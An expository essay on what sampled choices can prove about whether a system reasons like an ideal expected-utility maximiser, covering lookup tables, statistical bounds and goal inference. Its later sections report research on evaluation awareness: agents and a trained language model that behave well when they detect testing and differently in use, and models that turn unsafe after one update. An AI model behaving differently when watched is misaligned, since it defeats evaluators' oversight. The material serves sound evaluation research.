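# Testing from sampled choices whether a system reasons like an ideal agent

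## Choices, procedures and ideal reasoners

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, rather than about what is true. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often study it by comparing the choices of a system, such as a person, animal or computer program, with those of an ideal reasoner, whose choices they take as correct. The ideal reasoner is usually a Bayesian expected-utility maximiser. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of its beliefs when it gets new evidence, then picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

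The tester often has to use a black-box test, which examines only a system's inputs and outputs, not a program's code or a neural network's weights and activations. The tester collects a finite set of outputs, called the system's sampled choices, and may want to conclude from them that the system reasons as the ideal reasoner does. That conclusion can mean several things, which a small example helps to separate.

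### An umbrella and three programs

A program advises its owner each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it has a utility of −1, whatever the weather, and getting wet has a utility of −4. If the probability of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of −4p. The ideal reasoner maximises expected utility, so it carries the umbrella when −4p is less than −1, that is, when p exceeds 0.25.

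It rains on 20% of days, which gives a prior probability of 0.2. Dark cloud appears on 80% of rainy mornings and on 30% of dry ones; on all other mornings the sky is clear. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability, the probability of rain once the sky is known:

- after dark cloud, (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.40, so carry;
- after clear sky, (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.04 / 0.60 = 0.07, so leave.

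"Carry after dark cloud, leave after clear sky" is a policy, a rule that assigns a choice, possibly at random, to every input. A policy does not specify the procedure, the steps by which a system gets from its input to its choice. Program A does the calculation above. Program B looks up the answer in a table with two rows, one for each sky. Program C calculates as A does but with two wrong numbers, a prior of 0.4 and a penalty of 2 for getting wet. C therefore overestimates the chance of rain (0.64 after dark cloud, 0.16 after clear sky) and also uses a higher threshold for recommending the umbrella (0.5). These errors cancel, so C gives the same advice as A under both skies.

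A tester could watch the three programs for a thousand mornings and find no difference, because those mornings contain only two distinct inputs. Giving the programs a new kind of evidence makes a better test. Suppose the barometer falls before 70% of rainy days and 50% of dry ones, and the programs must decide before dawn, when nobody can see the sky.

| Program | Procedure | Dark cloud | Clear sky | Falling barometer |
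|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | calculates with the right numbers | carry | leave | carry (0.26, above 0.25) |
| B | reads a two-row table | carry | leave | no entry |
| C | calculates with two wrong numbers | carry | leave | leave (0.48, below 0.5) |

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of rain by the ratio of how common a sign is on rainy days to how common it is on dry ones. A starts from odds of 1 to 4 and recommends the umbrella when the odds exceed 1 to 3, so the ratio must be above 4/3. C starts from odds of 2 to 3 and requires better than even odds, so its cutoff is 3/2. A and C therefore disagree only when a sign's ratio falls in the narrow range between 4/3 and 3/2, as the barometer's does at 1.4. If C's wrong cost were 2.125 instead of 2, its cutoff would also be 4/3, and it would agree with A about every possible weather sign. A tester would then have to vary something else, such as the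 prior, to separate them.

### Three claims that a test might support

The weakest claim is that the system and the ideal reasoner made the same choices on the tested cases or, if the system is partly random, chose with the same probabilities. This is true of all three programs on the two skies. A stronger claim is that the system would also agree with the ideal reasoner on untested cases. This is a prediction, and it needs an assumption that connects the sampled cases to the rest. It is false of both B and C once the barometer is added. The strongest claim is that the system uses the same procedure as the ideal reasoner. The adjusted version of C shows that this can be false even when the two agree on every sign, tested or not. Certifying any of these claims means establishing it with a stated error bound under stated assumptions, and the assumptions differ from claim to claim.

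In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished the computational level, which concerns what a system computes, from the algorithmic level, which concerns how it does so. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey of the field, report that Knauff and Spohn use these levels to separate output-oriented from process-oriented views of rationality. Agreement, tested or untested, belongs to the computational level, and sameness of procedure to the algorithmic one. On the two skies, A and B compute the same thing by different algorithms. C is harder to place, since it runs A's formula on different numbers. It applies Bayes' rule but doesn't hold the ideal reasoner's beliefs. Anyone making a claim about procedure therefore has to state how finely they are describing it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi add that researchers mostly assess behaviour because it is easier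 to observe than reasoning.

### Block's lookup table

Program B resembles a well-known, much larger example in the philosophy of mind. In the Turing Test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argued against the idea that doing well in such a conversation is enough for intelligence, by which he meant the possession of thought or reason. He first strengthened the idea. Human judges are easy to fool, so he dropped the judge and granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply. A paralysed person may be intelligent but unable to reply, so he spoke of a capacity to reply. The revised view was that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

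His counterexample begins with all the strings of sentences that people could type in an hour, a very large but finite number. Programmers pick out every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and store these strings in a simple machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints that string's second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. Its replies are always sensible because of the programmers' cleverness, and Block judges that the machine itself "has the intelligence of a toaster".

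Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians who behaved like people but had quite different mental mechanisms. Psychologism excludes at least one kind of procedure but does not require any particular one. A tester who wants to show that a system reasons by the same steps as an expected-utility maximiser therefore has to show much more than Block required for intelligence.

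McDermott questioned the verdict on the toaster. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he imagined an automatic process that rewrites a computer model of a human mind as a table of its answers. Programmers use similar transformations to speed up ordinary software. He argued that anyone who would grant mental states to the model should also grant them to the optimised version, so nobody can dismiss the table out of hand. In the same way, someone could run program A once under each sky and save the answers as program B. McDermott's argument bears on whether to call B intelligent, but B still follows a different procedure from A, since it does no calculation on the morning itself and has no answer for the barometer.

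### Whether the table could exist

Many of Block's critics reply that no such machine could exist. Descartes had already argued, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing test*, that it is impossible for all practical purposes for a machine to have enough separate "organs" to act in every contingency of life as reason makes people act. Block raised the objection against himself, estimating that an hour's conversation would require 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott counted more carefully. He estimated that even if each of the judge's turns is limited to 500 characters and consists mainly of common words, there are about 10^367 possible inputs at a single turn. That is far more than the number of Planck volumes (the natural unit of volume in fundamental physics) in the observable universe, which is about 2 × 10^185.

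Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, asked how long a conversation the largest possible lookup table could sustain. At 200 words a minute and about 5 bits of information a word, speech carries roughly 17 bits a second, and each further bit doubles the number of conversations the table must cover. A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume, could cover conversations of up to about 610 bits, or 37 seconds by Shieber's calculation. A universe ten times older would add less than one second. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the store reduces the limit to 27 seconds. For a store one mile in radius with a terabit in each cubic centimetre, the limit is under 6 seconds.

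Block's main answer was that the machine need only be logically possible. His opponents were offering an account of what intelligence is, and even a physically impossible counterexample refutes such an account if it is conceivable. He also speculated that matter might somewhere be infinitely divisible, which would remove the limit on storage, and that programmers might find tricks to shrink the table. McDermott objected that nobody has shown how to make the table much smaller without solving the hard problems of language and knowledge that it was meant to avoid. Pruss (2024) restated Block's main answer, conceding that nobody could build the machine but denying that this matters.

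The two sides are largely answering different questions. Shieber accepts that intelligence does not follow logically from passing the test. McDermott quotes Copeland and Proudfoot, who think that Turing never offered a definition of thinking and claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well thinks. Someone testing a real system is also working in the actual world, where the physical limit on storage is useful evidence. If a system answers well across a space of inputs far too large to store, it has not stored all the answers.

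That does not rule out B when there are few inputs, as with the umbrella, because the table would be small. It does not rule out C either, because C is not a table. C handles new evidence and is as compact as A, so no argument from the size of the universe counts against it.

### Dennett on being predictable as a believer

At a conference in 1978, Daniel Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper by proposing to amend the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly by means that avert a combinatorial explosion, the runaway growth in the resources the table needs as conversations lengthen. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it puts a condition on internal processing. He added that some variant of his machine might qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, while human beings might fail if a system has to avoid it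 altogether.

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett bases his account of belief on a way of predicting behaviour that he calls the intentional strategy. The observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and uses a little practical reasoning to predict from them what it will do. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as needed. On this view, a system is a believer if and only if its behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way.

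The word "voluminously" matters, as Dennett's example of a lectern shows. One could describe the lectern as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believing that it is already there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that. Such a description is slightly more useful for a thermostat, which Dennett is willing to grant a handful of very thin beliefs. Program B belongs near the thermostat, since anyone who has seen its two rows gains nothing by attributing beliefs about rain to it.

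Program C raises a different difficulty. A tester who knows only its advice under the two skies can read it as having a prior of 0.2 and minding a soaking at 4, or as having a prior of 0.4 and minding it at 2. Dennett accepts that two rival readings may predict a system about equally well, and that one pattern in behaviour does not rule out another. He thinks this hardly matters in practice for human beings, because their many connections with their surroundings leave little room for rival readings. He borrows John McCarthy's comparison with coded messages, where a longer message is less likely to make sense under two unrelated decodings. Whether more choices do narrow the readings is partly a mathematical question. C's code contains 0.4 and 2, but a tester cannot learn this from its advice under the two skies, which fits both readings.

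Dennett and Block disagree about intelligence, but their views on procedure are closer than that dispute suggests. Dennett separates two empirical claims. The first is that the intentional strategy picks out a real pattern in behaviour, which he regards as confirmed beyond doubt. The second is that a roughly matching pattern in the brain produces the behaviour, with an inner state corresponding to each belief. He thinks some version of the second claim will probably prove true, but he insists that it does not follow from the first.

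His reason for expecting it is again combinatorial explosion. Making a designed system handle ten percent more inputs tends to multiply its internal complexity many times. But the brain is finite, compact and quick, so it must use some economical principles of representation. Much like Shieber's argument, this one uses behaviour and a limit on size to conclude that the system is not a giant table inside. It does not help us choose between A and C.

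### Which reasoner counts as ideal

So far A has served as the standard, but researchers do not agree that it should. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi find no single definition of a rational agent in AI, and they set out four goals that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, distinguished:

- Perfect rationality means maximising expected utility with every action.
- Calculative rationality means that the agent would eventually arrive at the best choice, though perhaps too late to use it. An umbrella program that finishes after its owner has left the house meets this standard.
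- Bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea, means satisficing: taking the first option that reaches some aspiration level and looking no further.
- Bounded optimality means doing at least as well as any other agent could with the same computing resources.

The differences matter because calculation takes time. Someone who never looks at the sky and never carries the umbrella loses 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 a day on average. A's policy reduces this by 0.24 to 0.56, of which 0.4 comes from carrying the umbrella on the 40% of mornings with dark cloud and 0.16 from the occasional soaking after a clear sky. But if the arithmetic takes time worth 0.3 each morning, A's total loss is 0.86, which is worse than never carrying the umbrella. B gives the same advice after a glance at a table, so its total loss stays near 0.56. By the standard of bounded optimality, B is the better reasoner on these two skies, and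 a test that marked it down for not calculating would penalise good design.

Animals face the same trade-off. McKay and Dennett observe in *Evolving beliefs* that limited time and resources often favour "fast and frugal" methods, which can produce many errors. They recommend a second system, where the animal can support one, to monitor the results and discard the bad ones.

A different ideal can also change which choices count as correct. Suppose a satisficer aims to keep the expected cost of each morning at 1 or less, and considers the umbrella first. Carrying it meets that aim, so the satisficer carries it every day, whether the sky is clear or dark. A tester who compares these choices with those of an expected-utility maximiser will record a mistake on every clear morning, which is 60% of the sample, while a tester who uses Simon's standard will record none.

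## How much a sample of choices can prove about agreement

### Counting agreements

Suppose a system disagrees with the ideal reasoner on a share e of inputs. If a tester draws m inputs independently at random, the system and the reasoner agree on all of them with probability (1 − e)^m. When e is 0.1%, the probability of 1,000 agreements in a row is 0.37, so a run of that length is only weak evidence that e is lower. The probability of 3,000 in a row is just under 0.05, so after a run of that length the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that e is below 0.1%.

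The tester needs about ln(20)/e draws for 95% confidence and ln(100)/e for 99%. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint on testing AI systems, calculates these as 2,996 and 4,606 draws for e = 0.1%. One miss raises the 95% figure to about 4,700, provided the tester planned in advance to allow for a miss and did not keep drawing until the numbers looked good.

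The 95% means that if e were 0.1% or more, a tester would see a clean run of this length less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that e is below 0.1%, which also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. (A tester who started out thinking every value of e equally likely would get almost the same figure.) Even with an error rate of 0.1%, a system that makes a million choices a day could get a thousand of them wrong. Ruling out an error rate of one in a million takes three million draws.

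The draws also have to be independent. A tester who uses three thousand rewordings of one gamble learns a lot about how the system chooses in that gamble but little about how it chooses in others.

Most importantly, the guarantee holds only for the mix of inputs that the tester sampled, with each input occurring as often as it did in the sampling. In the umbrella example, after a thousand mornings of agreement, the tester can put disagreement between programs B and C below 0.3% on mornings when the sky is visible. That bound is correct, since their true rate of disagreement on those mornings is zero. But the owner can't rely on it when the programs have to use a barometer before dawn.

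A tester can extend the guarantee to a different distribution by assuming a limit on how much it differs from the one used in testing. If no input is more than k times as common in use as in testing, the share of disagreements in use is at most k times e. With k = 10, a bound of 0.1% becomes 1%. If some inputs occur in use but never in testing, no value of k satisfies this condition.

### Systems that choose at random

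Language models usually pick their outputs partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different choices. The calculation still works if the ideal reasoner has one correct choice for each input. Each draw is then a random input with one random output, and e is the average probability of a mismatch. But sampling each input only once does not show whether the system is always wrong on 0.1% of inputs or wrong 0.1% of the time on every input. To find out, the tester has to repeat inputs.

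Counting matches fails when the ideal reasoner randomises. Against a skilled opponent at rock-paper-scissors, the ideal policy plays each move with probability 1/3. A second player with the same policy will make the same move in a third of rounds, and so will a player who always plays rock.

The tester therefore has to compare probabilities. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of outputs. The player who always chooses rock is at a distance of 2/3 from the ideal policy, which chooses rock with probability 1/3. The distance is also the lowest mismatch rate two policies could have if someone coordinated their random choices, so it is a natural extension of e.

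### "No significant difference"

Suppose the ideal reasoner chooses between two options with equal probability, and a system picks the first option 60% of the time. A tester collects 50 of the system's choices and runs an ordinary significance test, which counts a difference as significant only if a system that chose 50–50 would produce a split at least that uneven less than 5% of the time. With 50 choices, at least 33 must be for the same option. That happens in only 24% of experiments, so in the other 76% the tester can truthfully report "no significant difference" about a system that is ten percentage points off.

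A tester who treats the absence of a significant difference as a match can make a match easier to report by collecting less data. With only five choices, the tester can never find a significant difference, because even five identical choices would occur one time in 16 by chance.

An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would still count as a match, say five percentage points. The test then assumes that the difference is at least that large, and the tester claims a match only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. A system that chooses exactly 50–50 needs about 860 draws for an 80% chance of passing. With a margin of one point, it needs 25 times as many, about 21,400. The run of 3,000 agreements works the same way, with a margin of 0.1%.

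### When there are many possible outputs

The obvious way to test a policy with more than two outputs is to estimate the probability of each output and compare it with the ideal. For n outputs, this takes a number of draws at least proportional to n, according to *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010). A tester who only wants to know whether two policies match needs fewer draws if they count repeats. Suppose the ideal policy spreads its choices evenly over 10,000 outputs. Among 500 draws, about 12 pairs of draws will give the same output. A policy that uses only half the outputs, equally often, will produce about 25 pairs. The tester can detect this difference even though 500 draws cover at most 5% of the outputs.

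If the tester can calculate the ideal reasoner's probabilities, the number of draws this kind of test needs to detect a distance t grows in proportion to √n/t². If the tester can only sample from both policies, the number grows as the larger of √n/t² and n^(2/3)/t^(4/3). *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2013) proved that this second rate is the best possible. Raising the confidence level takes comparatively few extra draws. Under the formula in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020), going from 95% to 99.9% confidence increases the terms that depend on n by between a third and a half.

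These tests distinguish a policy that matches the ideal exactly from one at least t away. A policy at least t away will probably fail, so a pass is good evidence that the distance is smaller. But a policy only slightly off may fail too, and a real system is unlikely to reproduce the ideal probabilities exactly. A fair test of such a system must be tolerant, meaning that it also reliably passes any policy within some smaller distance. *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* (2021) explains that, for evenly spread distributions and other natural cases, a tolerant test needs a sample that grows almost in proportion to n.

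| The tester wants to | Draws grow with | If n grows 100 times, draws grow |
|---|---|---|
| detect a distance of t from known probabilities | √n | 10 times |
| detect a distance of t between two sampled policies | n^(2/3), for large n | about 22 times |
| do either, and also pass near matches | almost n | almost 100 times |
| estimate every probability | n | 100 times |

*The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) shows that, when the ideal probabilities are known, a test can pass policies that differ slightly from the ideal without needing more than the ordinary sample size. If n is the number of options and t is the distance at which the test should reject a policy, this holds for policies within a distance of about 1/√n or t/n^(1/4), whichever is smaller. For n = 10,000 and t = 0.1, both are 0.01.

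In the worst case, all these methods are impractical for free text. McDermott estimates that there are 10^367 possible turns of 500 characters, and even the square root of that number is more than 10^183. Testers therefore give the system a short menu of options or sort its answers into a few categories, so any certificate covers only that menu or those categories. A policy also has separate probabilities for every input. To test them all at once, the tester treats each pair of input and choice as one output, so n is the number of inputs times the number of choices.

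### Inputs that are rare in testing and common in use

Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that its manufacturer tests where it seldom snows and that someone in a snowy region then buys. More careful statistics cannot remove the problem this example introduces. The car behaves just like a safe one except on certain inputs, which make up a share e of the inputs in testing and a larger share d in use. L is the average loss on these problem inputs minus the average loss on the rest. If each disagreement with the ideal reasoner counts as a loss of 1, then L = 1 describes a system that always disagrees on problem inputs and never on others.

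A passive tester, who draws m inputs at random from the test distribution, sees no problem input with probability (1 − e)^m. In that case the system's answers are the same as a safe system's. Yet the average losses of the two systems in use differ by at least dL, so any estimate the tester gives must be well off for one of them. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two, the expected error is no smaller than

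(dL/4)(1 − e)^m.

If e = 0.0001, d = 0.5, L = 1 and m = 1,000, then (1 − e)^m is 0.905, and the expected error is at least 0.125 × 0.905 = 0.11. This bound is cautious, since a tester who has seen nothing wrong and estimates the midpoint, 0.25, will be off by 0.25 either way. Bringing the bound below 0.01 takes about 25,000 draws.

The zero-failure calculation is still correct here. After a thousand agreements, it gives a disagreement rate in testing below 0.3%, and the true rate is 0.01%. But problem inputs are 5,000 times as common in use as in testing. Multiplying 0.3% by 5,000 gives a limit above 100%, so the test places no useful limit on the disagreement rate in use.

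An adaptive tester, who chooses each question based on earlier answers, might do better. For example, a tester who thinks of snow can look for cases that involve it. For the worst case, Srivastava assumes that problem inputs are scattered so irregularly that every question has the same chance e of hitting one, however the tester chooses it. The expected error is then at least (eL/4)(1 − me), or about 0.00002 with the numbers above. The bound is tiny because inputs scattered this way are, on average, as rare in use as they are in testing. It does not show that an adaptive tester would miss a loss of 0.5.

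Srivastava adds a cryptographic assumption to get a large gap against an adaptive tester. The assumption is that whoever supplies the inputs when the system is in use holds a secret that makes problem inputs easy to find, while the tester lacks the secret and has limited computing power. These are worst cases, and Srivastava does not claim that ordinary training produces them.

The preprint also covers a white-box test, in which the tester has a probe, a classifier that reads the system's internals and flags when the system is handling a problem input. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both problem inputs and other inputs, Srivastava's formula gives a sample size of about 62,000 from use and the same number from testing to estimate the loss in use to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. This sample size does not depend on e.

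This result assumes that the tester knows the probe's error rates and has inputs from the system's use. Knowing the error rates normally means having already found and labelled enough problem inputs to measure them. A tester who has inputs from use and can score the system's answers to them can count the failures directly, and about 740 such inputs give the same accuracy without a probe.

The proof also makes a mistake in correcting for the probe's errors. Suppose 10% of inputs are problem inputs with a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. The true average loss is 0.10, but the corrected estimate converges to about 0.01 as the tester collects more samples. Different algebra would fix the correction, so a good probe could still help a tester who has inputs from use but cannot score the answers. But the stated sample size does not follow from the proof.

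### Systems that can recognise a test

If problem inputs never come up in testing, e is zero and the passive bound stays at dL/4 however long testing continues. This can happen through evaluation awareness, in which a system's behaviour depends on signs that someone is testing it. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) reviews evidence that frontier models can tell evaluations from ordinary use at rates well above chance, and that larger models do this better.

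Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, sets out what follows for a tester who wants to know whether a system really has the values its makers intended. The argument applies equally to a tester who wants to know whether it is an expected-utility maximiser. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tester observes only a finite set of interactions.
- The system's possible policies include some that respond to signs of testing.
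- Two of the possible policies coincide on everything the tester observes and differ elsewhere.

The two policies then give every possible test result the same probability, so no test confined to those interactions can tell them apart. The proof is short because the third assumption nearly states the conclusion. Evaluation awareness is a reason to take that assumption seriously, because signs of testing may be what separates the observed interactions from the rest. If so, more testing of the same kind will never reach the rest.

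Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing deadly lava. In testing, blue guardrails always mark the safe bridge, but in use they are present only half the time. One agent avoids the lava regardless, while the other takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky short cut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test runs, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%, with no significant difference. In use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.381%. An equivalence test would not have helped, because the two agents matched in testing to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.

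In a second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced normal use. It did this on every new prompt, as long as the announcement used the familiar words. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and gave neither label in two thirds of the cases. So such policies exist and are easy to train, but a tester who varied the wording would soon have noticed something odd about this one.

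Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can change between testing and use. The total variation distance between the system's behaviour in the two settings is at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information between what the system observes and which setting it is in. I measures how much the observations reveal about the setting. If the only clue is a sign that points to the right setting 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and the distance is at most 0.1. A system that disagrees with the ideal reasoner on 0.1% of inputs in testing could then disagree on at most 10.1% in use. If the sign is right 90% of the time, the limit rises to 0.86 and is of little help.

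*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues that behaviour alone can never establish that a system cannot recognise tests. A system that confuses two inputs has to treat them alike, so a tester who can tell them apart will eventually detect the confusion. But a system that makes finer distinctions than the tester does can answer as if it made only the tester's. Passing a test therefore shows that the system can make at least the distinctions tested, but not that it can make no others.

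The tester has more control over the inputs than over the system's abilities. If the test inputs are a random sample of those in use, and nothing else about the setting differs, the system has no way to recognise the test, and I is zero. But testers can score only problems whose ideal answer they can calculate. Few real decisions come with stated probabilities and utilities, so a problem that states them is likely to look like a test.

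### Agreement that does not survive an update

Even a tester who could check every input would learn only about the system as it stands. For example, the adjusted version of umbrella program C, with its penalty of 2.125, agrees with A on every weather sign. Suppose the owner moves to a wetter town and resets the stored chance of rain to 0.5 in both programs. A will now recommend the umbrella whenever a sign's ratio (how common it is on rainy days compared with dry ones) exceeds 0.33, but C will recommend it only above 0.89. The same edit has therefore made the programs disagree on signs with ratios between those two values.

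Neural networks can also behave identically while differing internally, and on a much larger scale. In the simplest case, a network multiplies its input by two stored numbers, a and b. Its output equals its input when a = 1 and b = 1, and also when a = 10 and b = 0.1. Training changes a and b by small steps, each in proportion to that number's effect on the error. The product then changes by an amount roughly proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the first network and about 100 for the second, so the same training example changes the second network's behaviour about 50 times as much.

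Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues generalise this point in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (ICML 2026). They call a model aligned if it avoids a given set of undesirable answers. They prove that, under mild conditions, an aligned model has a counterpart that answers every input identically but gives an undesirable answer after a single training step, even if the training data are harmless. No black-box test can distinguish the two, even with unlimited questions. The number of undesirable answers that can be hidden in such a model grows with its number of spare parameters.

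They then trained two language models to behave well until they received a single update on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples, and badly afterwards. The altered version of Llama-3.2-3B gave safe responses to 95% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, before the update and 9% after it. The same update left the original model at 97%. An update on mathematics problems left the altered model at 92%, and the researchers could not produce the large drop in safe responses with much smaller training steps.

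Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training leads to such models. They also note that their altered language models, unlike the pairs in the theorem, did not behave exactly like the originals before the update, so thorough testing might in principle have exposed them. Still, a certificate of agreement covers only one version of a system, and the tester has to start again after an update.

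### When a finite test is enough

Santos-Grueiro notes that a tester could avoid the theorem's conclusion if the possible policies were restricted enough. One such restriction, which computer scientists have studied since the 1950s, is to assume that the system is a finite-state machine. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its current state and the input it receives determine its output and its next state.

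Edward Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, proved that no finite experiment can identify a sequential machine if there is no limit on how many states it may have, because some other machine would have given the same results. He also proved that if two states of a machine with N states behave differently, some sequence of at most N − 1 inputs will reveal the difference. This makes it possible to test whether a system is equivalent to an ideal reasoner. If the ideal reasoner is a machine with n states and the system has at most m, the tester tries every sequence of n + m − 1 inputs, restarting the system before each one. If the outputs always match, the two machines will agree on all inputs, however long the sequence. This conclusion has no probability of error and does not depend on any distribution of inputs.

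An ideal umbrella adviser that looks only at today's sky has one state. Suppose the program under test has at most ten states, perhaps because it remembers something about earlier mornings. It can reach any of its states within nine mornings of a restart, so if it ever gives wrong advice, some sequence of ten skies after a restart will reveal the error. With two possible skies each morning, the tester needs 2^10 = 1,024 runs of ten mornings. The tester cannot safely skip any of them, because a ten-state program can give wrong advice in only one of these runs. A limit of 30 states would require about a billion runs, and a limit of 100 would require about 10^30.

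In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (1978), Tsun Chow reduced the number of tests the method needs when the ideal machine has several states. The tester takes the system through every transition in the ideal machine, then applies short sequences that check which state it has reached. If there are k possible inputs, n states in the ideal machine and at most m states in the system, this takes at most about n² × k^(m−n+1) sequences. That number is modest if the system has no more states than the ideal machine, but each possible extra state multiplies it by k.

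A language model running on a digital computer is, strictly speaking, a finite-state machine whose state is the text it can currently read, but the resulting limit on its number of states is too large to be useful. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that could read only 1,000 of them at a time would have up to 10^5,000 states, and current models read far more. A model may use only a few states when it makes simple choices, but its choices cannot establish this, because a machine with many states can behave like one with few for as long as any given test lasts. A smaller limit would have to come from studying the model's internals or from building the system so that the limit holds.

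For narrow tasks, a developer could put the model behind an interface that accepts only a fixed list of prompts, clears all memory between them and removes randomness from the output. With 100 values each for the prior, the strength of the evidence and the loss from a mistake, the list would have a million prompts, and a tester could run every one. That would show whether this version of the model agrees with the ideal reasoner on the list, but not what it would choose if the same problems were worded differently.

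## What theorems say about inferring beliefs and goals from choices

A tester who runs every prompt on a list still learns only what the model chooses. An expected-utility maximiser also has beliefs and goals, but the tester can infer these from its choices only in combination. This is why umbrella program C could give the same advice as A while using two wrong numbers.

The trade-off is exact. Suppose a program starts with odds o of rain, puts the cost of getting wet at L and the cost of carrying the umbrella at 1, and maximises expected utility. It recommends the umbrella when a weather sign's ratio exceeds

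1 / (o × (L − 1)).

A tester who tries every possible sign can find this cutoff but nothing more, and the cutoff depends only on the product o × (L − 1). For A, the product is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. It is also 0.75 for a program that gives rain even odds and sets the loss from getting wet at 1.75, and for one that gives rain a 5% chance and sets the loss at 15.25.

A tester can tell these programs apart by changing the stakes. If a fee raises the cost of carrying the umbrella to 2, A's cutoff rises from 4/3 to 4. The cutoff of the program that expects rain 5% of the time rises only to 2.9, and the program that puts the cost of getting wet at 1.75 never recommends the umbrella. The tester can work out both o and L from a program's old and new cutoffs, but only by assuming that the program maximises expected utility and treats the fee like any other cost.

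A single choice can even fit opposite goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. An observer could tell which by watching her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards.

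### One policy, many goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function represents the agent's goals by giving a number to each action in each state. Researchers have long known that the answer is not unique. For example, doubling every reward changes neither the best policy nor the agent's preferences, so this ambiguity is harmless. Another ambiguity arises when different goals make the same behaviour optimal in one environment. An observer can resolve it by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments.

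Armstrong and Mindermann add another ambiguity, which arises when the observer does not know how rational the agent is. Observing the agent in more environments need not resolve it. They describe an agent as a pair of a reward function and a planner. The planner maps any reward function to a policy, so it covers all the agent's skill, biases and errors. A pair is compatible with a policy if the planner returns that policy when given the pair's reward function.

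Every reward function is part of some compatible pair, because a planner can ignore its input and always return the observed policy. The agent's behaviour therefore rules out no goal at all, even if the observer knows the whole policy. Three of the compatible pairs are especially simple:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner returns this policy whatever the reward. On this reading, the umbrella adviser wants nothing and gives its advice by reflex.
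- The reward is 1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The adviser wants only to give the advice it gives, and always succeeds.
- The reward is −1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The adviser dislikes giving this advice, but always acts against its own wishes.

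The second pair matters most for a test of ideal reasoning. Under it, any policy, however foolish, counts as perfect maximisation. So the claim that a system maximises its utility rules out no choices until the tester limits what the utility can depend on.

### Whether simplicity picks the right goal

When several explanations fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A short piece of code can produce the policy from any compatible pair by running the planner on the reward function. Another short piece of code can produce each of the three pairs above from the policy. All three are therefore almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

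Simplicity also barely distinguishes a person's true goals from their exact opposite. If a planner and a reward function together fit the policy, so does the pair that reverses the sign of every reward and the way the planner responds to rewards. This reversal takes only a little extra code. Counting running time as well as code length does not help much, since the planner that ignores its input is also fast.

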